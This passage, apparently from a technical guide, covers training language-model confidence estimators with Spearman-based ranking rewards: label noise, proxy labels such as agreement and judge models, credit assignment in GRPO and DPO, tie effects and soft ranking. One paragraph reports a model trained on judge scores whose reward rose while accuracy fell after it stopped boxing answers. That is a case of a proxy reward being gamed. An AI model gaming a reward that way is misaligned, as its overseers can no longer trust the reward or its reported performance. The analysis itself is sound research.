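3. Across all prompts, compute the Spearman correlation $r$ between the first and second pass rates.
4. Estimate the reliability of the full eight samples as $R=2r/(1+r)$, which is the Spearman–Brown formula.
5. Take the square root of $R$.

With evenly spread pass rates, $r$ is 0.67, which gives $R=0.8$ and a ceiling of 0.89, as before. The team can still compute $r$ even though it deleted its answers. For a stored pass rate of 0.75, it can write down six ones and two zeros and shuffle them. Averaging $r$ over several shuffles makes the estimate steadier. Ties need average ranks, and the result is approximate when there are many of them.

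If an estimator scores 0.80 against these labels, its correlation with the true pass rates is probably about $0.80/0.89=0.90$, where 0.89 is the ceiling. A team that doesn't know the ceiling might spend weeks trying to fix the estimator when the main problem is the test labels.

Noise in the pass rates also inflates Brier scores computed against them. Yang and colleagues show that subtracting the average of $\hat p(1-\hat p)/(K-1)$ removes this inflation. The correction is the same for every estimator, so it doesn't change their ranking.

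### More prompts or more samples

Suppose the team can afford 80,000 graded answers. For a linear probe trained with squared error, the variance of the fitted weights is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{U+W/K}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts and $U$ is the variance in true pass rates that the probe cannot predict. The table assumes evenly spread pass rates and a probe that can predict half of their variance.

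| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Variance relative to the middle row |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 1 |
| 1,250 | 64 | 5.7 |

If new prompts were free, the team should always add prompts rather than draw more samples per prompt. But usually someone has to find new prompts and supply the right answers. If a new prompt costs as much as $a$ graded samples, the best number of samples per prompt is $\sqrt{aW/U}$, which is 10 for $a=25$ under the same assumptions.

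Yang and colleagues' results fit this. They trained probes on the same prompts with 10 samples each instead of 100, and the Brier scores hardly got worse. On TriviaQA, the score went from 0.110 to 0.112 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and improved from 0.103 to 0.086 for gpt-oss-20b. They didn't use the saved samples to label new prompts, so the experiment shows only that the extra 90 samples per prompt added little.

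With a ranking reward, there is a reason to draw more than one sample per prompt, because fewer samples produce more ties. If pass rates are evenly spread and each prompt is sampled $K$ times, two prompts tie with probability $1/(K+1)$, so half of all pairs tie at $K=1$ and one in nine at $K=8$.

Test prompts need more samples than training prompts because label noise limits the score itself. Yang and colleagues used 200 samples per prompt as a reference and found that Brier scores and the ranking of methods were stable at 100 in most of their settings. The team could keep eight samples per training prompt and collect 64 to 100 for each of several hundred test prompts.

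You can also give some prompts more samples than others. *TRACE* (2026) uses a learned predictor of difficulty to allocate rollouts when training agents, and evaluates the predictor with Spearman correlation because order matters more than calibration for allocation. But unequal $K$ makes some labels noisier than others, so the true order may no longer earn the highest expected Spearman correlation. If the labels will feed a ranking reward, keeping $K$ equal is safer.

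### Agreement as a substitute for grading

Many prompts have no known right answer to grade against. The easiest proxy label to compute is agreement, the share of sampled answers that match either the most common answer or a reference answer from the same model.

If a prompt has one right answer and the model gives it most often, agreement equals the pass rate apart from sampling noise, so it ranks such prompts in the true order. If the most common answer is wrong and has a share $a$, the pass rate is at most $1-a$, so higher agreement means the model is more reliably wrong.

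| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Agreement | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| True pass rate | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Agreement ranks the first three prompts in the same order as the pass rate. Adding the fourth, where the model repeats the same mistake, lowers the Spearman correlation between the two from 1 to −0.2. An estimator trained on agreement labels would learn to be most confident about the prompt that the model nearly always gets wrong.

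Taking more samples doesn't fix this. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, Yang and colleagues found that the Brier score of agreement worsened from 0.127 with 5 samples to 0.141 with 20. They explain that when the most common answer is wrong, extra samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats it. On SimpleQA, where Olmo-3-7B-Instruct answered just 2% of questions correctly, agreement over 20 samples had a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.013 for the probe trained on pass rates.

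Agreement can still be very useful if the team grades a small part of its data. In *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 answers to each of more than 560,000 factual questions and measured how many matched the model's greedy answer (the one it gives when it always picks the most likely next token). For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA, agreement was highly correlated with the share of correct answers but generally higher than it. An estimator trained first on agreement and then on pass rates for 1,000 questions reached about 98% of the performance of one trained on correctness labels for every question. This is good evidence for factual questions, but it doesn't show that 1,000 labels would be enough for maths or code.

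Questions with several right answers cause the opposite error. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* describes a model asked to name a headache drug. It answers correctly 18 times out of 20, but splits those answers between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, so its agreement score is only 0.3. To measure the effect, the researchers built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six right answers, using the same templates throughout. These are the results for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

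| Right answers per question | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0% | 55.4% | 59.9% | 61.7% |
| Average agreement | 51.3% | 48.9% | 40.2% | 35.9% |

The questions get easier from left to right, but agreement falls. The drop is larger for the 70B model than for the 8B model, perhaps because the larger model can answer more of the questions correctly.

Agreement's AUROC for ranking answers fell from 0.80 on questions with one right answer to 0.75 on the full mixture. The paper says calibration collapses on mixed questions, but that seems too strong a description of this drop in ranking. The paper's own method, which adds the probabilities of all the sampled answers, scored 0.77 on the mixture. A team with mixed questions would probably gain more by rewriting them so that each has one right answer, or by ranking each type separately.

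Other internal signals look worse than agreement. Ghimire and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on maths with three rewards, each based on how concentrated the model's token probabilities were. Accuracy rose during the first pass through the data and then collapsed, and the average reward had almost no correlation with accuracy over the 300 training steps. The introduction extends this finding to agreement among samples, but the paper's plots don't include agreement. The plots also show only averages over time, not whether the signals rank prompts correctly.

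Another test in the same paper is closer to the team's problem. Ghimire and colleagues scored the untrained model's answers to MATH-500 with self-certainty, which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform. Their reported effect size is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

### Judge models and human ratings

A judge model reads an answer and estimates whether it is right. On the same MATH-500 answers, Ghimire and colleagues also tested GenPRM-7B, a judge that reasons about each step of a solution before scoring the answer. Its scores had an AUROC of 0.89.

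A judge can make many mistakes and still keep prompts in the right order. Suppose it accepts right answers with probability $t$ and wrong answers with probability $f$. The expected share of answers it accepts is

$$q(x)=f+(t-f)\,p(x).$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same for every prompt and $t>f$, this rises with $p(x)$, so the expected order is correct. The labels are badly calibrated, but a ranking reward doesn't use their values. However, the smaller gap between prompts makes sampling noise more harmful.

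The labels can rank prompts in the wrong order when the judge's error rates vary by prompt. With $t=0.9$ and $f=0.1$, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.3 gets a label of 0.34. A second prompt with a pass rate of only 0.2 gets 0.58 if the judge accepts half of its wrong answers. This is most likely when the judge makes the same mistake as the answering model. The model then repeats one wrong answer, the judge accepts it every time, and the label approaches 1. A judge from a different model family may help, and one that can run code or look up facts should help more.

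The team could also use the judge's own confidence. In *CAMEL* (2026), a Qwen3-14B judge chose the better of two responses, and it was right more often when the gap between the log-probabilities of its two possible verdicts was larger. The team could send cases with a small gap to a person, since dropping them would remove many of the hardest prompts from the training set.

The evidence doesn't always favour judges. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared several scores that need no extra training and found that the model's own confidence separated right from wrong maths solutions better than a general language model acting as judge. Confidence also did better than perplexity, which, according to the paper, has the weakness of including the probabilities of many irrelevant tokens. Self-certainty also averages over every token, which might explain some of its poor result above. The team should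 therefore test any proxy on its own prompts.

A judge that works well for labelling can still be a poor source of reward for training the model to answer. When Ghimire and colleagues trained the model on GenPRM's scores, those scores kept rising while measured accuracy suddenly fell. The model had stopped boxing its answers, so part of the fall reflects the judge and the grader treating unboxed answers differently.

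Another option is to have several people score each answer, perhaps from 1 to 5, and average the scores for each prompt. The averages rank the prompts correctly if raters use the scale the same way and give higher scores to prompts with higher pass rates. If lenient raters see one set of prompts and strict raters another, the labels partly reflect how lenient the raters were. Assigning prompts at random and subtracting each rater's average score reduces this problem.

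Raters should judge the model's answers instead of guessing how hard the prompt is, since people and models find different things difficult. Raters can also miss a wrong answer the model repeats if it sounds plausible and they don't know the subject. Adding raters reduces random disagreement but doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

For any of these proxies, the team should grade a few hundred prompts properly and compute the Spearman correlation between the proxy and the pass rates. It should also inspect prompts with a high proxy label and a low pass rate, because the overall correlation can be good even when a small group of answers is confidently wrong.

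### When labels go stale

If the answering model is still in training, its stored labels can quickly become wrong. In Ghimire and colleagues' experiments, six passes through the data with ground-truth rewards raised Qwen2.5-3B's GSM8K accuracy from 69% to 85%, while six passes with self-certainty as the reward lowered it from 69% to 1%.

Ranking labels can stay correct after some changes that make calibration labels wrong. If every pass rate rises but the order stays the same, rank-based targets are still correct, while a calibration target of 0.6 may now be far too low. However, training rarely helps all prompts equally, so the stored order can also become wrong. For example, one prompt's pass rate may rise from 0.4 to 0.9 while another's stays at 0.5 because the model never learns the missing fact.

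Keeping the answering model fixed avoids stale labels. Ni and colleagues did this by freezing the model's weights and training only LoRA adapters and an output layer for the confidence score. If the model must learn answers and confidence together, recomputing pass rates at each step, as in CoCA, also avoids stale labels but requires a grader throughout training.

To check stored labels, the team can draw new samples for a few hundred prompts and correlate the new pass rates with the old ones. Even if the model hasn't changed, the expected correlation is only about $R$, which is 0.8 for eight samples per prompt and evenly spread pass rates. In that case, a result near 0.8 would be no cause for concern, but 0.6 would suggest that the order of the prompts has changed. The team should also compare the average pass rates, because Spearman correlation can't detect a change that raises or lowers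 every prompt's pass rate together.

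## Turn Spearman correlation into a reward

Spearman correlation gives one number for a whole batch of confidence scores, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each output. The main difficulty in using Spearman as a reward is credit assignment, or deciding how much of the correlation to attribute to each output.

### Why a shared batch score doesn't work

Suppose the team draws five prompts with stored pass rates of 0.125, 0.375, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0, and the model writes several confidence scores for each. The simplest reward, one correlation for the whole batch given to every output, would make every GRPO advantage zero because all the outputs for a prompt would earn the same reward.

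The team could make the rewards differ by splitting the outputs into smaller batches, each with one confidence per prompt, and rewarding each output with its batch's correlation. Two such batches might look like this.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pass rate | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | |
| Batch A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
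| Batch B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In batch A, the model correctly ranks prompt 3 in the middle, but that output gets a reward of −0.6 because the model swapped prompts 1 and 5. In batch B, it wrongly ranks prompt 3 at the top and gets a reward of 0.7. GRPO would therefore make a confidence of 0.95 more likely for prompt 3 and 0.6 less likely. These errors would average out over enough batches, but that could take a very long time. If all $n$ prompts contribute equally to the variation in the reward, each accounts for only $1/n$ of the variance.

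A confidence estimator usually scores one prompt at a time, so its individual outputs have no Spearman correlation to use as a reward. *FinRankGRPO* (2026) avoids this problem by training a language model to write ranked lists of financial assets. It rewards each list with its Spearman correlation to the true order of returns, so ordinary GRPO works.

*DIRECTOR* (2026), a recommendation method, addresses a problem closer to the team's. Its evaluator gives a single score to a whole list of recommended items, which provides little information about each choice. *DIRECTOR* starts from an older list, replaces its items with the new ones one position at a time, and credits each position with the resulting change in score. The same idea works for confidence scores.

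### Hold the other prompts fixed

The team can change one prompt's confidence at a time and see how the correlation responds:

1. Draw $n$ prompts with their stored pass rates, and sample $G$ confidences for each.
2. For each prompt, pick one of its $G$ confidences at random as its reference.
3. Take one prompt and put each of its $G$ candidates in place of its reference, leaving the references of the other prompts unchanged.
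4. For each candidate, rank the $n$ confidences and compute their Spearman correlation with the pass rates. This is the candidate's reward.
5. Turn the $G$ rewards into advantages or preference pairs, do the same for the other prompts, and update the model.

In the five-prompt example, suppose the references for prompts 1, 2, 4 and 5 are 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the candidates for prompt 3 are 0.6, 0.95 and 0.2.

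| Candidate for prompt 3 | Confidence ranks of prompts 1 to 5 | Sum of squared rank differences | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| 0.95 | 1, 2, 5, 3, 4 | 6 | 0.7 | −0.71 |
| 0.2 | 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 6 | 0.7 | −0.71 |

The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.141, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update makes 0.6 more likely and the other two less likely. The rewards now differ only because of what the model wrote for prompt 3.

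Every value strictly between 0.5 and 0.8 earns the same reward as 0.6, because all of them put prompt 3 in third place.

| Confidence for prompt 3 | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Between 0.5 and 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Between 0.8 and 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Above 0.9 | 0.7 |

If the candidates were 0.55, 0.6 and 0.75, all three advantages would be zero. Another batch might contain a prompt with a pass rate of 0.625 and a reference of 0.7, in which case 0.75 would get a lower reward than 0.6. Training on many batches therefore narrows the range of confidences that work well for a prompt, but it never fixes the scale because the reward depends only on order.

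With 64 prompts and eight candidates per prompt, computing the rewards requires sorting 64 numbers 512 times, which takes far less time than generating the outputs.

Holding the other prompts fixed doesn't change what the training optimises. Let $c_i$ be the confidence sampled for prompt $x_i$, and let $c_{-i}$ be the confidences for all the other prompts. The gradient of the expected correlation is

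$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[\rho]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb E\bigl[\rho(c_i,c_{-i})\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c_i\mid x_i)\bigr].$$

For each prompt, the team can subtract any number that doesn't depend on $c_i$ without changing this expectation. One such number is the average reward of the prompt's other candidates, measured against the same references. Subtracting it removes much of the noise from the other prompts, which is what went wrong with batches A and B. GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group, including the candidate itself, but that only multiplies the result by $(G-1)/G$. (Dividing by the standard deviation does change the objective, because it changes how much each prompt counts.)

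The team could also use the average of each prompt's $G$ confidences as that prompt's reference. The average is steadier than a randomly picked confidence, but using it optimises a slightly different quantity.

All the candidates for a prompt can share one label as long as each gets its own reward. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7B agent on recorded attempts at tasks in a simulated online shop. At each recorded step, the model sampled eight outputs, each with a confidence that the attempt would succeed, and all eight were labeled with the attempt's recorded result. The reward compared each confidence with a running average of the confidences on attempts with the opposite result. AUROC on held-out tasks rose from 0.50 to 0.85.

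That gain probably overstates how much the agent learned about its chances. Only 8% of the untrained model's outputs contained a readable confidence score, and Hathidara counted the rest as 0.5. In another run in the same environment, a simple predictor using only step number and output length had an AUROC of 0.80. But after Hathidara removed the part of the confidence that these two variables could explain, the trained model's AUROC was still 0.81.

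The method needs some variety among the candidates. If the model writes 0.9 for a prompt 90% of the time, all eight samples will be 0.9 in 43% of groups, and those groups provide no signal. Sampling at a higher temperature during training helps, as does a short round of supervised training on examples with varied confidence scores.

### Preference pairs and ORCE

To use DPO instead of GRPO, the team turns the rewards into preference pairs. In the example, it can prefer 0.6 to 0.95 and 0.6 to 0.2, but it can't pair 0.95 with 0.2 because they have the same reward. Keeping both pairs is better than keeping one, because the first alone would mostly teach the model to lower its confidence on this prompt, and the second alone would mostly teach the model to raise it.

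Pairs go out of date as the model changes. Suppose training lowers the confidence for prompt 4 from 0.8 to 0.55. A score of 0.6 for prompt 3 now puts the two prompts in the wrong order and earns a reward of only 0.9, while 0.52 earns 1.0. The old pairs would still favour 0.6, so the team should compute new references and pairs after every round of training.

ORCE (Li et al., May 2026) is the closest published example. It fixes the answer before estimating confidence, which makes the comparison between candidates cleaner because they differ only in how they express confidence in that answer. Its rank-based objectives encourage the model to be more confident in responses that are more likely to be correct, as estimated from sampled completions.

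According to Rodriguez and Rohrbach, ORCE trains a separate confidence model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. ORCE chooses the preferred output based on how much each confidence contributes to the correlation, and the five-prompt procedure above is one way to compute that contribution.

Li and colleagues report better calibration and failure prediction on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, with answer accuracy largely preserved. A ranking objective should improve failure prediction, but the better calibration is more surprising because such an objective doesn't directly reward accurate probabilities. The calibration improvement might come partly from the supervised fine-tuning.

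Rodriguez and Rohrbach argue that a reward of this kind dilutes the learning signal, because a single output barely affects a correlation computed over many. When they adapted ORCE's reward to GRPO, the trained model could not accept any maths answers at a 5% error limit.

### How a large pool weakens the reward

Start with a perfect order and move one item $k$ places. Its own rank is now off by $k$, and each of the $k$ items that it passed is off by one. The sum of squared rank differences is therefore $k^2+k$, and the correlation falls by

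$$\Delta\rho=\frac{6(k^2+k)}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With $n=5$ and $k=2$, this gives the drop of 0.3 from the example. Rodriguez and Rohrbach used pools of 384 for their maths training. With $n=384$ and $k=100$, the drop is about 0.001, even though the item has moved past more than a quarter of the others.

For larger pools, the drop is roughly $6(k/n)^2/n$, so doubling the pool halves the drop when an item moves past the same share of it. These are the drops when an item moves past a quarter of the pool.

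| Items in the pool | Places moved | Drop in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.029 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.0062 |
| 384 | 96 | 0.0010 |

The effect of a ranking mistake also depends on whether the items ranked are completions or prompts. The pool of 384 consisted of 12 prompts with 32 completions each. All 32 completions of a prompt share the same label, so reordering them among themselves doesn't change the correlation. Moving one completion past all the completions of the next three prompts lowers the correlation by 0.0013. With a single reference per prompt, $n$ is 12 and the same mistake lowers it by 0.042, or 32 times as much. The team should therefore rank prompts rather than every rollout.

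With 12 references, the reward is noisy because it depends heavily on which confidences were picked. The team can reduce this noise by scoring each candidate against several random sets of references and averaging the results.

### Whether normalising the advantages fixes this

If Spearman is the only reward, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales small differences in reward back up. Rewards of 0.951, 0.950 and 0.950 give advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, the same as in the five-prompt example. GRPO code usually adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The standard deviation here is about 0.0005, so a constant of $10^{-6}$ makes almost no difference, but $10^{-4}$ would shrink the advantages by about a sixth.

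However, the division also gives small differences the same weight as large ones. A group whose best and worst candidates are one place apart gets advantages as large as those in a group where they are 300 places apart. With eight samples per prompt, a difference of one place could easily come from noise in the labels.

Hathidara's results suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can matter. One experiment compared GRPO with RLOO, using the same ranking reward and a small penalty on extreme scores for both. Over two runs each, RLOO had AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.88, and GRPO had 0.61 and 0.68. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group, which for a group of eight differs from subtracting the group average only by a factor of 8/7. The division is therefore a likely cause of the gap, though the experiment doesn't isolate it from other differences between the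 two methods.

Multiplying the reward by $n$ and skipping the division is a safer way to restore its size. In a pool of 384, moving one item 100 places from a perfect order then lowers the reward by 0.41, while moving it one place lowers the reward by 0.00008, so large mistakes still count for much more than small ones. Dividing by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch has a similar effect.

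DPO also ignores the size of the reward, so dilution should hurt ORCE's original DPO training less than the GRPO adaptation that Rodriguez and Rohrbach tested. But DPO has the same problem with noise, since a reward difference of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.1. To limit this, the team can set a minimum reward gap for making a pair. With 64 prompts, a gap of 0.0025 corresponds to moving one prompt about ten places from its position in a perfect order.

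None of these changes rescues the shared batch score. Normalising it would enlarge the noise from the other prompts along with the signal.

Normalising also works badly when the model receives several rewards. The GRPO code in *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds up the weighted rewards and then divides the total by its standard deviation. Suppose four of eight outputs are correct, correctness has a weight of 0.5 and ranking has a weight of 0.1. The weighted correctness rewards alone have a standard deviation of 0.25. A difference of 0.001 in the ranking reward then changes the advantage by $0.1\times0.001/0.25=0.0004$, while the difference between a right and a wrong answer changes it by 2.

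According to *AnchorCredit* (2026), GDPO avoids this by standardising each reward within the group before combining them. The ranking reward's weight then determines its influence, but standardising can again exaggerate small differences. *AnchorCredit* itself assigns each kind of reward to the parts of the output it concerns. The team can avoid most of the problem by fixing the answer and training only the confidence, as ORCE does, because correctness then doesn't vary within the group.

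### How ties encourage the model to repeat scores

Many of the team's labels are tied because there are only nine possible pass rates. Suppose four prompts have labels of 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the model gives them confidences of 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. Both prompts labeled 1 rank above both prompts labeled 0, so this should count as a perfect order. But the tied labels have average ranks of 1.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 3.5, while the confidences have ranks of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the Spearman correlation is about 0.89 instead of 1.

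The formula for Spearman that works with ties, which *TRACE* also uses, is

$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_c,R_p)}{\operatorname{std}(R_c)\,\operatorname{std}(R_p)},$$

where $R_c$ and $R_p$ are the ranks of the confidences and the pass rates. For the four prompts it gives $4/\sqrt{5\times4}=0.894$. If the model writes 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 instead, the ranks match exactly and the correlation is 1.

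The reward therefore encourages the model to repeat scores. With the other prompts held fixed, changing the first confidence from 0.1 to 0.2, so that it matches its neighbour, raises the reward from 0.894 to 0.943.

The effect depends on how many labels are tied. If the confidences are all different, the highest possible correlation is

$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\sum_j (t_j^3-t_j)}{n^3-n}},$$

where $t_j$ is the number of prompts that share the $j$-th label. In a large batch with equal numbers of prompts at all nine pass rates, the maximum is 0.994, so there is little to gain from repeating scores. If 70% of the prompts have a pass rate of 1 and the rest are spread evenly over the other eight values, the maximum is 0.81.

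Repeated scores lose useful information. Two prompts labelled 0.75 might have true pass rates of 0.65 and 0.85, and the model could learn to tell them apart from patterns in the other prompts, but this reward is higher if it gives both the same score. Many models already tend to repeat scores. Rodriguez and Rohrbach found that a model trained only for correctness used just four confidence values on a test set of 1,000 maths problems.

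The simplest remedy is to take the spread of the confidences out of the denominator:

$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(R_c,R_p)}{\operatorname{var}(R_p)}.$$

This reward is 1 for any order consistent with the labels, whether or not prompts with the same label have tied confidences, so the four-prompt example earns 1 either way. If the model gives every prompt the same confidence, the reward is 0 instead of undefined. Ties between prompts with different labels still lower the reward. If the model writes exactly 0.8 for prompt 3 in the five-prompt example, tying it with prompt 4, the new reward is 0.95, while the ordinary formula gives 0.975.

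Breaking ties among the confidences at random has the same effect on average, up to a constant factor. Breaking ties among the labels doesn't work, because repeating scores would still increase the reward. In the four-prompt example, distinct confidences would get 0.8 on average and tied ones 0.894.

These changes stop the reward from encouraging repeated scores, but they don't encourage the model to use more values. The team can ask for a score from 0 to 100, or for three decimals. It can also add a reward for variety. Rodriguez and Rohrbach use

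$$1-2\,\frac{n_{\text{sim}}}{|\mathcal S|},$$

where $n_{\text{sim}}$ is the number of confidences in the pool $\mathcal S$ that are within 0.01 of the one being scored. A score that a quarter of the pool shares earns 0.5, and a nearly unique score earns almost 1. They pair it with a reward for using parts of the scale that few other outputs use. Both need small weights, because they reward the model for giving different scores even when it has no reason to tell two prompts apart.

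A term that only keeps scores away from 0 and 1 can make the ranking worse. Hathidara added the term $4c(1-c)$, which is highest when the confidence $c$ is 0.5. Average AUROC fell from 0.75 without the term to 0.68 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.56 at the largest weight tried.

### What happens when the labels are only right or wrong

If the team has only one graded answer per prompt, every label is 0 or 1, and maximising Spearman is the same as maximising AUROC. To see why, suppose $n_1$ prompts have label 1, $n_0$ have label 0, and no two confidences are equal. Let $A$ be the AUROC.

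A prompt with a label of 1 ranks above a share $A$ of the prompts with a label of 0, on average. Among themselves, the prompts with a label of 1 have an average rank of $(n_1+1)/2$, so their average rank in the whole batch is

$$\frac{n_1+1}{2}+n_0A.$$

The average rank of all the prompts is $(n+1)/2$, so the prompts with a label of 1 are $n_0(A-\tfrac12)$ above it. Similarly, the prompts with a label of 0 are $n_1(A-\tfrac12)$ below it. The tied label ranks are $n_0/2$ above and $n_1/2$ below their own average. Multiplying these differences and adding them up over the batch gives

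$$n\operatorname{cov}(R_c,R_p)=\frac{n\,n_0n_1}{2}\left(A-\tfrac12\right).$$

The squared differences from the average add up to $n(n^2-1)/12$ for the confidence ranks and $n\,n_0n_1/4$ for the label ranks. Dividing by the square root of their product gives

$$\rho=(2A-1)\sqrt{\frac{3\,n_0n_1}{n^2-1}}.$$

The square root depends only on the labels, so within a batch, a candidate that raises either $A$ or $\rho$ raises both. For the four prompts with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1, $A=1$ gives $\rho=\sqrt{12/15}=0.894$, as before. The modified reward from the discussion of ties simplifies to $r=2A-1$, with or without ties.

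The formula also shows why Spearman scores can be hard to compare across datasets. In a large dataset where half the labels are 1, a perfect AUROC corresponds to a Spearman correlation of 0.87. If 90% of the labels are 1, it corresponds to only 0.52.

When a prompt labeled 1 moves above one labeled 0, AUROC rises by $1/(n_0n_1)$. The team can instead set the reward for a right answer's confidence to the share of wrong answers with lower confidence, and the reward for a wrong answer's confidence to the share of right answers with higher confidence. These shares don't shrink as the pool grows, so this version avoids dilution.

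Hathidara's ranking reward is a smooth version of this idea. For a successful attempt with confidence $c$, it is

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{c-\mu_{\text{lose}}}{0.1}\right),$$

where $\mu_{\text{lose}}$ is a running average of the confidences on failed attempts. If that average is 0.6, stating 0.7 earns 0.73 and stating 0.9 earns 0.95. For a failed attempt, the reward is $\sigma((\mu_{\text{win}}-c)/0.1)$. Hathidara says that this reward uses only the order of the confidences, but it also depends on how far each one is from the average. That is partly an advantage, because the reward has no flat stretches like the one between 0.5 and 0.8.

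We can also count pairs when pass rates lie between 0 and 1, but the pairs have different weights. When prompt $i$ moves above prompt $j$, the sum behind the covariance changes by $R_p(i)-R_p(j)$, the difference between their label ranks. In the five-prompt example, moving prompt 3 above prompts 4 and 5 changes the sum by $-1-2=-3$. The maximum sum is 10, so the reward falls by 0.3. Misordering two prompts with neighbouring labels lowers the reward least. This is useful with noisy labels, because noise is most likely to put those pairs in the wrong order.

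### Ranking losses for a probe

A plain probe produces no candidates to compare, but the team can train it by ordinary gradient descent using smooth approximations to the ranks.

*SoDeep* (2019) trains a separate network on synthetic data to imitate the ranking function. The main model then learns by minimising the squared difference between the approximate ranks of its scores and the true ranks, over many groups of examples. *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) computes soft ranks directly and uses them for a differentiable version of Spearman correlation.

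Their method treats every ranking of $n$ items as a point in space and fills in the region between these points. It divides the scores by a constant $\varepsilon$ and finds the point in that region nearest to the result. The coordinates of that point are the soft ranks. A very small $\varepsilon$ gives the ordinary ranks, and a very large one gives every item nearly the same rank. For the five confidences from the earlier example, with the lowest ranked 1, the soft ranks are as follows.

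| Confidence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft rank, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Soft rank, $\varepsilon=0.15$ | 1 | 2.17 | 2.83 | 4.17 | 4.83 |
| Soft rank, $\varepsilon=0.25$ | 1.72 | 2.52 | 2.92 | 3.72 | 4.12 |

At $\varepsilon=0.05$, every gap between neighbouring scores is larger than $\varepsilon$, so the soft ranks equal the ordinary ranks. A small change in a score doesn't change them, and the gradient is zero. At 0.15, the scores 0.5 and 0.6 are close enough to affect each other's soft ranks, as are 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.25, every gap is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and the soft ranks are a shifted and stretched copy of the scores. The loss then measures the ordinary correlation between the raw confidences and the ranks of the pass rates. This still gives a useful gradient, but the sizes of the scores now matter as well as their order.

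The team therefore needs to choose $\varepsilon$ to suit the spacing of its scores. Blondel and colleagues found that tuning it was unnecessary in their label-ranking experiment, but important in a classification task where they first squashed the scores to between 0 and 1. They explain that some models can absorb $\varepsilon$ by scaling their own outputs, and a linear probe without a final squashing step can do this. So the team should probably apply soft ranking to the probe's raw score, before any logistic function. It should also limit the size of the weights, or the scores may spread out until the gradient disappears.

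To train the probe, the team computes soft ranks for a batch of prompts and minimises one minus their correlation with the ranks of the pass rates. Dilution matters much less here because the gradient for each prompt is exact rather than estimated from a few samples. A larger batch shrinks this gradient, but a higher learning rate can compensate. Tied labels still pull scores together, and dividing the covariance by the variance of the label ranks helps here too.

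Blondel and colleagues' method takes time proportional to $n\log n$, so batches of thousands of prompts are practical. *SoftJAX & SoftTorch* (2026) has current implementations of this and other soft ranking methods, including a smoother variant. Some alternatives take time proportional to $n^2$, which is only about 150,000 comparisons for a batch of 384 prompts.

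## Consider other ranking rewards

Spearman correlation gives every part of the order the same weight, so swapping the two safest prompts lowers the reward as much as swapping the two hardest. A team that plans to accept only its safest prompts may prefer a reward that depends more on the top of the order. It may also want a simpler reward, such as one that compares two outputs at a time.

### Compare two answers to the same prompt

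Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images. For each question, the model writes eight answers with confidences, and a grader marks them. The method then pairs every right answer $i$ with every wrong answer $j$ to the same question and computes the penalty

$$\max\bigl(0,\;m-(c_i-c_j)\bigr),$$

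where $c_i$ and $c_j$ are the confidences and the margin $m$ is 0.05. If the right answer has a confidence of 0.70 and the wrong one 0.68, the penalty is 0.03. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the penalty is zero. Each answer's reward falls by the penalties of the pairs it belongs to.

The team can't use this loss, because all eight answers to a prompt share one stored pass rate.

A second loss in the same method compares the model's confidence on a clean image and a degraded copy, with the same question. It penalises the model unless its confidence is lower on the degraded copy, by a margin that grows with the amount of damage. This loss needs no labels, and the team could imitate it by deleting supporting passages from a prompt. But it assumes that the damage makes the question harder. In Cui and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained for correctness alone scored 63.0% on clean images and 61.8%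 on badly degraded ones, so the damage justified at most a small drop in confidence.

For that model, averaged over all levels of damage, comparing answers raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.6% but also raised ECE from 0.330 to 0.340. Comparing images lowered ECE to 0.305. Using both gave 63.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.284. The paper reports no AUROC or other ranking measure, so it doesn't show whether the ranking loss improved the ranking.

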